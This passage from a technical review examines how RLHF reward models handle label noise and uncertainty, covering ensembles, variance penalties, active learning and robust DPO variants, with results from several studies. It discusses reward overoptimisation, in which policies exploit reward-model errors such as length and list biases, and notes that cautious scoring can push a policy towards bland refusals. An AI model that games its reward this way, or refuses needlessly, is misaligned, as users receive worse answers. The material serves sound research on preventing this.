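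Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors of this kind after reinforcement learning. In their helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training, roughly half of the outputs were lists, both for policies trained on three of the five individual reward models and for the policy trained on the whole ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. The ensembles were of the more varied kind, whose members are pretrained separately. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but far from the training data all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that dropout may fail in the same way. A linear head becomes more uncertain when a response has unfamiliar features, but only if the embedding represents them.

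Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a general version of this limit. They treat the ensemble members as independent draws from one training process and average their scores. As the number of members $n$ grows, the optimal policy for the average approaches the optimal policy for the process's expected reward, and the gap in true reward between the two policies shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. If the expected reward equals the true reward, a large enough ensemble therefore gives a policy close to the best one. But if every run learns from the same wrong labels, the expected reward contains their errors, and adding members only brings the ensemble closer to that flawed reward.

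Suppose each model scores a response 2 points too high because of a shared error, and independent errors add a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging five models reduces the independent error to about 0.22, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.05, but both averages are still about 2 points too high. An interval of two standard deviations across the models' scores extends only 1 point on either side of the average, so it misses the true score. A developer could reveal some shared errors by training the models on labels from different groups of annotators, including one group that had to open every link.

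### What more data, more people and better questions can reduce

| Source of uncertainty | Where it appears | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Few comparisons of this kind | Wide spread between models | More pairs of this kind |
| Random slips | Smaller margins | Several votes per pair, or a corrected loss |
| Differences in taste | Small margins | Nothing, though more people measure the split better |
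| A question that people read differently | Small margins | A clearer question, or separate questions |
| A mistake most annotators share | Neither | Better instructions, or annotators who can spot it |

When annotators' preferences differ, adding annotators reduces uncertainty more than collecting extra labels from the same people. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good responses half of the time on average, but their personal rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Ten annotators label 1,000 such pairs each. If the 10,000 labels were independent, the standard error of the estimated average rate would be 0.5 points. It is actually 3.2 points because only ten people were sampled, so an interval that treats the labels as independent would be about six times too narrow. The dataset is about as informative as 240 labels from 240 different people. Doubling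 the number of people would lower the standard error to 2.3 points, while doubling the number of labels per person would barely change it.

Asking better questions can reduce the variation in annotators' answers, which hiring more annotators cannot do. In *Safe RLHF*, for example, agreement was higher when annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately.

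## Acting on uncertainty when optimising and when asking for labels

Training pushes a policy towards responses that score highly, and some responses score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. The learned reward then keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. A developer who can measure the reward model's uncertainty can either lower the reward for responses whose scores are uncertain or ask people to judge them.

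### Three ways to combine an ensemble's scores

Suppose $K$ reward models give a response the scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$. The developer can reward the policy with their mean, with the lowest score, or with the mean minus a penalty for variance:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k, \qquad r_{\text{worst}} = \min_k r_k, \qquad r_{\text{pen}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (r_k-\bar r)^2.$$

Here three models score two responses, and $\lambda$ is 0.5:

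| | Scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 9, 9, 1 | 6.33 | 1 | −0.78 |
| Response B | 6, 6, 5 | 5.67 | 5 | 5.56 |

A has the higher mean, but B wins under the other two rules. With the variance penalty, B wins whenever $\lambda$ is above about 0.05. That threshold depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the means and quadruples the variances.

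The worst-case rule has no such setting, but it becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows. If the members' errors are normally distributed, the lowest of three scores averages 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten averages 1.54 below. The rule also needs centred scores.

The lowest score in the ensemble overstates a response's quality only if every member overestimates it. Using that score as the reward therefore protects the policy from an error as long as at least one member doesn't make it, but not from errors that all members share.

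### The first tests

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the three rules using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model's scores determined the correct labels. In the noisy version, the researchers mislabelled 25% of the pairs. Two annotators with that error rate would agree 62.5% of the time, near the bottom of the 60–75% range that the paper cites for agreement between people.

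The ensemble consisted of five reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, trained on the same labels with different random seeds. In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 candidates, all three rules for combining their scores raised the final gold score above that of a single reward model, by about 30% when the labels were clean and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

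Percentages of a gold score are hard to interpret because its zero point is arbitrary. Win rates against policies that used a single reward model are clearer. These come from the runs with 25% noise:

| Reward model size | Best-of-N, mean | Best-of-N, penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

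Averaging alone produced most of the benefit in best-of-N selection. The variance penalty mattered more in PPO, where the policy can keep moving towards outputs that one faulty ensemble member overrates. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold during PPO when the policy maximised the mean reward, but only by about 20% with a small variance penalty.

Optimising cautiously against an ensemble of reward models reduced overoptimisation in PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. Ensembles were still better at 35% noise and when PPO ran for 10,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000. Four or five members were usually enough.

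Random flips are a favourable test for an ensemble because they don't push every member towards the same mistake. One sample output suggests that mistakes the members share can remain. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that Seattle-Tacoma was a major hub. The policies trained with the two cautious rules avoided the repetition but put the airport 43 and 70 miles away, when it is about 14 miles from the city centre.

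In the same year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of separately pretrained reward models led to better policies than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, the kind Coste and colleagues used. Both kinds did better than single reward models. But even separately pretrained members all gave higher scores to lists and long summaries, and no rule for combining scores can remove a bias that every member shares.

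Both studies used models that are small by current standards. Their distinction between individual and shared errors has held up better than their effect sizes. Later work has looked for less compute-intensive ways to get several predictions from one model.

### Mixing a best guess with the worst case

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, argue that a purely worst-case objective is too cautious and produces mediocre results everywhere. They maximise a mixture instead:

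$$J = \alpha\, J_{\text{nominal}} + (1-\alpha)\, J_{\text{worst}}.$$

The reward model is a single 8-billion-parameter Llama model with five heads, each of which outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The head with the smallest standard deviation gives the nominal reward, and the lowest of the five scores is the worst case. The final score is a weighted average, with weight $\alpha$ on the nominal reward and $1 - \alpha$ on the worst case. Suppose response A has a nominal reward of 9 and a worst case of 1, while response B has a nominal reward of 6 and a worst case of 5. With $\alpha = 0.4$, A gets 4.2 and B gets 5.4, so B, the cautious choice, wins. With $\alpha = 0.6$, A wins with 5.8 to B's 5.6.

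The researchers trained policies with PPO and tested them on 16 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills. After 200 steps, mixtures with $\alpha$ at 0.4 and 0.6 scored 1.0 and 1.4 percentage points higher than training on the nominal reward alone. After 800 steps, the advantage was 2.4 and 2.0 points. On some benchmarks, such as grade-school mathematics, training on the nominal reward alone gave lower scores at step 800 than at step 200. These benchmarks mostly measure whether the policy kept its abilities, so they are weak evidence of whether people liked its answers more.

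In another test, Yan and colleagues trained one policy on the lowest of the five scores and another on the highest. The policy trained on the lowest score did better on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. It improved more slowly at first on some tasks, but its progress lasted, while the other policy eventually got worse. Yan and colleagues suggest that a prompt usually has several good answers, so a policy that misses one can still find another, but a policy that pursues a bad answer may keep pursuing it.

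Their theoretical argument is less convincing. They replaced the scores with random numbers and found that a policy trained on the lowest of five declined less than one trained on a single random score. They attribute this to the narrower range of the minimum, which makes it closer to a constant reward, from which the policy would learn nothing. But the mean of five random scores varies even less than the minimum (a standard deviation of 0.45 against 0.67), so by the same argument averaging should work better. A weaker signal also has much the same effect as a stronger KL penalty, so comparing the mixture with a retuned penalty would show how much taking the minimum adds.

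### Building the uncertainty into the reward model

The Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM) of Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, changes how the model learns its scores. It describes each response with about a thousand hidden factors and computes the reward as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k\,\phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\; \phi_k \ge 0.$$

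The activation $\theta_k$ measures how strongly the response shows factor $k$, and the weight $\phi_k$, which all responses share, determines how much that factor counts. Both are random variables, and a penalty in the training loss keeps their distributions near a prior that favours values close to zero. If one factor tracks length and another tracks safe refusals, the model can shrink the weight of the first without changing the second. A factor that helps explain only a few odd labels is unlikely to get a large weight.

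Duan and colleagues trained two Google models, each with about 2 billion parameters, on 40,000 preference pairs, with and without 25% label noise. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model and test | Ordinary loss, original labels | Ordinary loss, 25% noise | BNRM, original labels | BNRM, 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, held-out pairs | 68.8 | 66.0 | 74.2 | 71.8 |
| Gemma, RewardBench | 64.5 | 61.1 | 72.5 | 67.6 |
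| Gemma 2, held-out pairs | 74.5 | 71.2 | 77.2 | 74.6 |
| Gemma 2, RewardBench | 75.7 | 67.5 | 79.7 | 80.6 |

BNRM is more accurate than the ordinary loss in every row, mostly because it is more accurate even without noise. On held-out pairs, noise lowered its accuracy by 2.4 and 2.6 points, compared with 2.8 and 3.3 for the ordinary loss. On RewardBench, noise lowered BNRM's accuracy by more than the ordinary loss's with Gemma, but not at all with Gemma 2. GRM, an earlier method that keeps training the reward model to generate text while it learns to score, came within a point of BNRM on noisy held-out pairs and beat it with Gemma 2.

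In the same experiments, an ordinary ensemble trained without added noise was 0.3 to 1.1 points more accurate on held-out pairs than a single model, even with 400,000 training pairs. But Eisenstein and colleagues' results with 25 reward models showed that accuracy is a poor guide to how an ensemble would affect a policy.

BNRM did reduce one shared bias, the preference for longer responses. On a test in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.12 for BNRM. The evidence from trained policies is weaker. Duan and colleagues report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points on eight benchmarks for two 8-billion-parameter policies, but the individual scores in their table average to gains of 7.5 and 0.2. About two-thirds of the 7.5 comes from one trivia benchmark. Two experts compared 50 pairs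 of responses and preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and its starting point 31% of the time. That comparison doesn't show whether a policy trained with an ordinary reward model would have done as well.

### The cost of caution

We cannot tell from the scores 9, 9 and 1 which model is wrong. Response A might be flattering nonsense that two models overrated, or an excellent answer that the third underrated. If the reward model trained on English small talk were used to score answers to a legal question in Welsh, a correct answer in Welsh could easily get 9, 9 and 1, and a bland refusal in English 6, 6 and 5. Both cautious rules would then train the policy to refuse.

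A variance penalty affects training only when some responses to a prompt are less familiar, and so more uncertain, than others. If all the responses were equally uncertain, the penalty would lower their scores by the same amount and change nothing. Because it always favours familiar responses, the penalty works against a developer who wants the policy to produce better responses than those in its training data. This problem grows as the policy finds good answers that annotators have never seen.

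The penalty's effect also depends on which kind of uncertainty it measures. If a model's spread reflects differences between people, the penalty removes answers that some people love and others dislike. This may be right for dangerous requests, where a similar rule made Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward model safer but slightly less helpful. For a poem or a political question, the same rule would push the policy towards answers that nobody minds.

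An uncertainty penalty discourages the policy from producing unfamiliar responses, but it does not establish whether those responses are good. New labels can, so the penalty makes most sense as a temporary measure while annotators judge samples of the responses the policy has begun to produce.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Active learning means letting the current model decide which examples people should label next. The simplest rule picks the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50%. Another picks the pairs on which the members of an ensemble disagree most. A third calculates how much information the label should provide about which member is right:

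$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k).$$

Here $p_k$ is member $k$'s prediction, $\bar p$ is the average prediction, and $H(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. If two members both predict 50%, the expected information is zero, because either answer fits both predictions equally well. If one predicts 95% and the other 5%, the expected information is 0.71 bits. The first rule gives both pairs the same score, because the average prediction is 50% in each.

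All three rules can go wrong because the pairs that confuse a model often confuse people too. The responses may be nearly equal, the request may be ambiguous, or the answer may require knowledge the annotator lacks. OpenAI's researchers agreed least about the hardest summaries. In Wang and colleagues' data, human labels matched GPT-4's only slightly more often than chance on pairs with margins near zero.

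An allowance for annotators' mistakes can reverse the order in which pairs deserve attention. Suppose two reward models disagree sharply about a pair of long legal answers, which annotators misjudge 40% of the time. On a pair of recipes, the models disagree less, and annotators err only 5% of the time. The flip formula turns each prediction $p$ into $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$, which gives:

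| Pair | Models' predictions | Information, perfect annotators | Information, real annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal answers | 95% and 5% | 0.71 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Recipes | 90% and 50% | 0.15 bits | 0.11 bits |

A developer who ignores the crowd's labelling mistakes will send it the legal answers first and learn almost nothing from its labels, when a lawyer's label could be 30 times as informative.

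### D-optimal selection

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, borrow a rule from the statistics of experimental design. It treats the last layer of the reward model as a linear head and selects the batch of pairs that maximises the determinant

$$\Big|\sum_i \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,(z_{i,1}-z_{i,2})(z_{i,1}-z_{i,2})^\top\Big|,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the predicted preference and $z_{i,1}$ and $z_{i,2}$ are the embeddings of the two responses. The factor $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ favours close calls, and the rest favours pairs that differ in varied ways. A second version adds the labels that the developer already has, which turns the sum into the matrix $H$ of the Bayesian linear head.

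In the earlier example, $H$ had entries of 100 for friendliness and 4 for legal accuracy, so its determinant was 400. Adding a pair that differs in friendliness would raise it to 404, while adding one that differs in legal accuracy would raise it to 500, so the rule selects the legal pair. Finding the best batch exactly would take too long, so the researchers score each candidate separately by how much the determinant would fall without it. This shortcut can select near-duplicates because it doesn't recalculate the scores as the batch fills.

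Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using embeddings from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round they selected 125 to 1,000 pairs of responses and retrained a small reward network. The two D-optimal methods ranked responses best for a given number of labels and varied least between runs. Small batches with frequent retraining worked better than large ones. Every method also learned faster when pairs could include responses to different prompts, although people might find it odd to choose between replies on unrelated topics.

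Gold reward models supplied all the labels, so the experiment shows which pairs would be informative if somebody could judge them reliably, but not whether people can do so.

### No advantage on crowd labels

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested ways of choosing which comparisons to label, using simulated and human labels. They trained small reward networks to compare clips of simulated robots and mazes, with 60 chosen labels per task. Their own method tracks uncertainty in only 200 directions of the network's weights. It updates after every label and can produce 100 plausible reward models with little compute, which it uses to calculate how much information a new label is expected to provide.

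With simulated labels, roughly 5–15% of them wrong, choosing which labels to request by expected information clearly beat random choice for an ensemble and two Bayesian methods. It did not help with dropout, and the small gain for the paper's own method could be chance ($p = 0.077$). Choosing by disagreement or by predictions near 50% did not beat random choice for either of the two best-performing methods.

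They then repeated the test with labels from crowd workers. All five methods predicted the labels poorly, and none did better with chosen pairs than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers had different preferences, which a method designed for a single annotator can't represent. Careless answers on difficult clips would produce the same result, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The experiment also used tiny networks on control tasks, but Gleave and Irving had already found that selecting examples with an ensemble was no better than selecting them at random on Reddit summaries, so the failure is not limited to robots.

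When people disagree, the choice of which pairs to label can also change what the reward model learns. In the earlier example, where annotators split 60–40 over responses A, B and C, everyone preferred B to C. A rule that selects uncertain pairs would soon stop selecting B and C, and the pooled ranking would then put A first instead of B. A developer can limit this effect by choosing part of every batch at random, which also provides a fair sample for checking calibration.

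### A second label or a new pair

Labelling a new pair is usually more useful than relabelling an old one when the model has seen few pairs of that kind and annotators can judge them well. If label errors are random flips, several votes on one pair help less than one vote on each of several pairs, unless new pairs are expensive to prepare. A second label on the same pair is most useful when it could change how the developer uses the first.

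Suppose the flip rate is 20% and the reward model is well calibrated. If the model gave the recorded winner a 95% chance, the label is almost certainly right, and would still have a 95% chance of being right if a second annotator disagreed with it. If the model gave the recorded winner only a 5% chance, the label has a 17% chance of being right. If a second annotator disagrees with the label, that chance falls to 5%, and the developer can safely reverse it. If the second annotator agrees, the chance rises to 46%, and the pair needs a third opinion. These figures are consistent with the small gains from Chen and colleagues' targeted relabelling.

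The calculation assumes that the two annotators err independently. If the doubt is about a link that the first annotator probably didn't open, the second label should come from someone instructed to open it.

When the prediction for a pair is near 50%, collecting more votes of the same kind can't show whether the responses are equally good or people are divided. If the answer would change the policy's behaviour, as it might for a request that some people want the model to refuse, the developer should ask several people for their reasons and let them mark both responses as acceptable. Otherwise, the money is better spent on another pair.

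## Tests of several defences on the same data

To compare defences, researchers need to test them on the same labels with the same errors. They usually do this by simulating the annotators or by flipping labels in an existing dataset.

### Six simulated annotators

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is an early benchmark of this kind for simulated robots. A program uses the true reward to compare two clips of a robot, simulating one of six annotators. The "oracle" always picks the better clip, and each of the other five differs from it in one way. One follows the Bradley–Terry model, one reverses 10% of its choices, one skips pairs in which neither clip shows the desired behaviour, one calls close pairs ties, and one gives the most weight to the end of each clip.

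Lee and colleagues ran two training methods ten times each on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. Both methods often did badly with the scripted annotators that gave wrong labels, and label smoothing did not help. Ties and skipped pairs did not cause this problem. On the harder walking task, an annotator that used them was more useful than the oracle, which suggests that developers should let people decline to choose. Cheng and colleagues later used the same scripted annotators to test RIME.

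### Older losses under identical flips

In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) came closest to an independent re-test of the losses for language models. They reimplemented the main earlier defences and trained them all under the same conditions on AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. The table gives win rates in per cent, judged by a GPT model and averaged over three training runs.

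| Method | Approach | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Ordinary loss | 56.8 | 46.3 |
| Conservative DPO | Label smoothing | 60.5 | 46.9 |
| Robust DPO | Debiased loss | 62.1 | 50.4 |
| Dr. DPO | More weight on plausible labels | 61.6 | 52.5 |
| β-DPO | Adjusts β for each batch | 63.2 | 50.2 |
| fDPO | Filtering | 60.7 | 48.7 |
| SamS | Selects training pairs | 64.8 | 53.8 |
| PORT | Weights individual tokens | 67.6 | 53.6 |

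Every defence beat ordinary DPO on both models, although smoothing's lead on Qwen is small enough to be due to chance. The debiased loss beat smoothing on both models, as the theory predicts. The order of the others is less certain, because Robust DPO was ahead of Dr. DPO on one model and behind it on the other, and most results vary by about a point between runs.

PORT is Zhu and colleagues' own method. It compares the two responses token by token and gives less weight to positions where the rejected response's token is unexpectedly probable. They tuned its settings on held-out data, so the other methods may not have been tuned as well, even though the training conditions were identical.

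They also trained on HH-RLHF with 40% noise and measured the share of safe responses. With random flips, ordinary DPO scored 0.38, SamS 0.46, Dr. DPO 0.48 and PORT 0.53. When the errors fell mostly on close pairs, DPO still scored 0.38, but the other three fell to 0.43, 0.44 and 0.49. The defences still beat DPO, but testing only with random flips would have overstated their advantage.

The GPT win rates reported with these safety scores add little evidence. Of 23 distinct results, 22 lie within about 0.2 points of a single straight line relating win rate to safety score. Rounding the safety scores to two decimals could alone shift a result by 0.4 points, so two separate measurements should scatter more widely than this.

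### Flips that depend on length

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random label flips with flips that favour shorter responses. Their method, geometric anchor preference optimisation (GAPO), makes a small change to the policy's parameters in the direction that most reduces the average margin of a batch. It then gives less weight to pairs whose margins fall sharply. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF and measured accuracy on held-out labels.

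| Labels flipped | DPO, random | Dr. DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

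Dr. DPO beat ordinary DPO at every level of random label flips, but when 20% or more of the labels had length-dependent flips, it did worse than both DPO and guessing. This is probably because Dr. DPO gives more weight to labels that match the model's predictions. A rule about length is easy to learn, so the model soon predicts the false labels, and the correct labels that contradict them lose weight.

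GAPO held up better but only tied with DPO at 40%. Part of its advantage may come from measuring margins with each response's log-probability divided by its length, as SimPO does but DPO and Dr. DPO do not. The length test did not include SimPO, so it can't separate the effect of this correction from that of the weights.

GAPO's weights are a weak detector of wrong labels. In a run with 20% of labels flipped at random, 30.1% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth were flipped, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth. Most of the labels that GAPO down-weighted were therefore correct. GAPO also takes about twice as long per training step as SimPO.

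### Showing the method what the bias looks like

*One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a developer can collect examples of each bias. Its method, CNRPO, adds a special phrase to the prompts in those examples and trains the model to follow the bias whenever the phrase appears. In the main training run, CNRPO adds the biased model's margin to the policy's margin before calculating the loss. If the bias adds 3 to a margin of zero, the label's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.05. If the label contradicts the bias, so that the bias subtracts 3 instead, the weight rises to 0.95.

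The tests trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback, with 30% or 50% of the data following a preference for long answers. GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses to 150 prompts with those of a model trained by supervised fine-tuning.

| Method | Win rate, 30% bias | Average length (tokens) | Win rate, 50% bias | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2% | 407 | 35.5% | 418 |
| IPO | 45.2% | 372 | 43.3% | 426 |
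| Conservative DPO | 33.5% | 366 | 29.4% | 361 |
| Robust DPO | 57.0% | 450 | 58.3% | 472 |
| CNRPO | 48.9% | 363 | 46.2% | 352 |

Robust DPO won most often and produced the longest answers. Its debiased loss widens the margin between preferred and rejected answers, which amplifies any consistent bias in the labels as well as true preferences. If that bias made answers longer, a judge that favours length would reward them. Length can't explain all the results, since CNRPO beat ordinary DPO with shorter answers. Each win rate has a standard error of about four points, so CNRPO's lead over IPO could be due to chance.

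In a second test, the researchers took pairs in which the rejected response was much more harmful and reversed the labels. CNRPO's policies had the lowest harmfulness scores when these reversed pairs made up 5%, 10% or 15% of the data. At 15%, CNRPO scored 2.94, compared with 3.67 for DPO and 3.96 for robust DPO. When the data contained both biases, CNRPO again had the lowest harmfulness score and the shortest answers. But only CNRPO had examples of each bias to learn from. A fairer comparison would let the other methods use those examples too, for instance to train a filter.

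### When most of the labels are wrong

DPO-PRO starts from a soft label $q$, the estimated share of people who prefer response 1. It replaces $q$ with the least favourable value in a range around it:

$$\hat p = q \pm \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)},$$

where $\rho$ sets the width of the range and the sign is whichever contradicts the policy's current preference. Values outside 0 to 1 are cut off at those limits. If $q$ is exactly 0 or 1, the range has no width and the method is identical to DPO, so without further smoothing it has no effect on datasets with one label per pair.

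*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested it on UltraFeedback with Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true preferences, and GPT-4o mini compared the trained policies' responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Method | No flips | 30% flips ("low") | 60% flips ("high") |
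|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

DPO-PRO trailed DPO when no labels were flipped and when 30% were, and led by one to two points when 60% were. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, but at 60% most of the labels are wrong, and a method that doesn't reverse them can do no better than learn nothing.

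Suppose a pair has 90% true support for the right response and ρ is 0.1. At 60% flips, the soft label falls to 42%, which favours the wrong response. DPO-PRO then limits the harm by pushing the policy's margin back to zero, whichever response the policy prefers. At 30% flips, the soft label is 66% and still favours the right response, but the same caution removes most of this correct signal. DPO-PRO stops at a margin of 0.04, while DPO would fit 0.66.

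Kim and colleagues also applied the method to a maternal health programme in which staff can call 210 of 2,100 mothers each week. A language model writes a reward function for choosing whom to call. An earlier version of the work, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), reports that flipping 30% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate from 55.0% to 45.0% but raised DPO-PRO's from 35.3% to 63.9%. In the later version, which uses a smaller model, DPO-PRO's win rates were between 13.5% and 17.8%, and flipping labels raised some and lowered others. Such large and inconsistent effects suggest that the test is unstable. Kim and colleagues point out that GPT-4o mini's labels were already noisy, and that the extra noise may have reduced overfitting.

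### What a noise rate counts

Papers use "noise rate" for quite different things. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), for example, uses labels for which of two preferences is stronger, and its two noise tests add errors to those labels without reversing the ordinary preference labels. It reports that its methods held up when the errors fell on preferences of similar strength, but that results declined under uniform flips.

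| Experiment | Stated noise | Effect on the preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 10% mistakes | 10% reversed |
| Zhu and colleagues, random flips | 30% | 30% reversed |
| Afzali and colleagues, length | 30% biased | About 15% wrong if length is unrelated to quality |
| Afsharrad and colleagues, random replacement | 100% | 43% of labels that express a preference reversed |
| Kim and colleagues | "High", 60% | Most reversed |

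In their test with two biases, Afzali and colleagues used pairs whose preferred response was already much longer as the length "noise", so they left those labels unchanged. Afsharrad and colleagues use one-level moves to represent an annotator's poor calibration and random replacement to represent a complete lapse of attention.

### Bradley–Terry training against plain classification

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, tested whether a reward model needs the Bradley–Terry loss. Their alternative method labels every winning response "good" and every losing response "bad", trains an ordinary classifier on individual responses, and uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward. It ignores which responses were compared with each other, so a decent answer that lost to an excellent one counts as bad.

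The study covers more than 12,000 runs with six language models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. Gold reward models labelled pairs of responses, and wrong labels were more common on close pairs. The researchers varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%, trained small reward networks on 40,000 pairs and measured the gold reward after best-of-500 selection. Bradley–Terry training did better than classification when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, and worse above that.

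This is surprising because the simulated errors followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the ordinary loss already allows for such errors. The ordinary loss must therefore have done worse because the data were limited or because of how the networks fitted them. The classifiers' lead may not carry over to large reward models, or to random flips, which the study did not test.

Sun, Shen and Ton also reduced labelling errors by comparing responses to different prompts, because these tend to differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt. In their model of annotation, doubling the spread of scores raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%. Comparisons across prompts gave better reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. Gold models supplied these labels too, and people may find it harder to compare responses across prompts.

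### Replications and real annotators

Dr. DPO has the best replication record, though it is mixed. With 30% of labels flipped at random, it beat ordinary DPO in Zhu and colleagues' test on AlpacaFarm and in Kim and colleagues' test on UltraFeedback, but at 60% flips on UltraFeedback it did worse than DPO. In the maternal health test, its win rate at 30% flips was higher than DPO's in the earlier version (54.8% against 45.0%) and lower in the later one (12.1% against 13.8%). The results in the GAPO paper are not clearly a third confirmation, because its five figures for Dr. DPO under random flips match, to the first decimal place, those that Wu and colleagues originally published. Cho and colleagues followed the same protocol and may have reused the published numbers. Robust DPO's advantage over DPO was also replicated in Zhu and colleagues' test. Theory is little help in ranking these methods,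 since Im and Li leave the comparison of noise-robust losses with ordinary ones to future work.

Tests with real annotators are scarcer, and the annotators' errors are hard to count. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's labels contradicted the programmed reward on 60% of pairs in one dataset of a simulated hand manipulating a pen, and on 55% in another. To check the effect of such noise, the researchers flipped labels on four tasks with a walking robot. As the flip rate approached 50%, the methods they compared got worse and their own method's lead shrank. They conclude that poor labels limited their method's results on the pen tasks.

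Purely random labels would contradict the programmed reward half of the time, so random noise alone does not explain the first dataset's contradiction rate of 60%. Reversing every label in that dataset would lower the rate to 40%. The annotators may have judged something that the programmed reward leaves out, such as how smoothly the hand moved. If so, the labels could be accurate records of a different goal, and a loss that corrected them towards the programmed reward would remove information about what the annotators wanted.

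### Weaknesses of synthetic noise

Flips added to human labels come on top of existing errors. If a share $e$ of labels is already wrong and the researchers flip a share $f$ at random, the total is

$$e + f - 2ef,$$

because some flips correct earlier mistakes. Adding 20% flips to data that are already 25% wrong gives 35%. An experiment that reports results from 0% to 40% flips would then cover true error rates from 25% to 45%. A loss that assumes a flip rate of 20% would correct for only part of the noise.

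The starting error rate is seldom known. In a small diagnostic sample from HH-RLHF, Zhu and colleagues' reward model disagreed with about 29% of the original labels, but some of those disagreements may have been the model's mistakes. The error rate of the held-out labels is uncertain too. A model that has learned the annotators' shared errors scores higher on HH-RLHF when the held-out labels contain the same errors, so the GAPO table partly measures agreement with them.

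Researchers can avoid this by labelling the data with a gold reward model, as Kim and colleagues and Sun, Shen and Ton did. But if the same model also scores the results, a policy can score higher by learning that model's quirks. GPT judges provide a separate check, although they tend to rate long answers more highly, which can favour a method that makes answers longer.

Some defences also receive information that a developer wouldn't have. In the film-review experiment, robust DPO used the true flip rate. Clean validation data give a similar advantage, because a developer could use them to estimate the flip rate, train a filter or improve the reward model directly. A fair test would tune every method on equally noisy data and count any trusted labels as part of the data that method requires.

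The choice of noise matters most. Random flips favour ensembles and the debiased and symmetric losses. Dr. DPO collapsed under length-dependent flips, which shows that a ranking based on random flips can be a very poor predictor of results under another kind of error. Similarly, Wu's reversal of close pairs did far more harm than random flips at the same rate.

### Comparisons at equal cost

None of these experiments compares voting, a corrected loss and an uncertainty penalty on the same budget. Chen and colleagues compared voting with single labels at equal cost, but they used language classification tasks and did not test a corrected loss. Coste and colleagues compared ensembles with single reward models, but not with extra votes.

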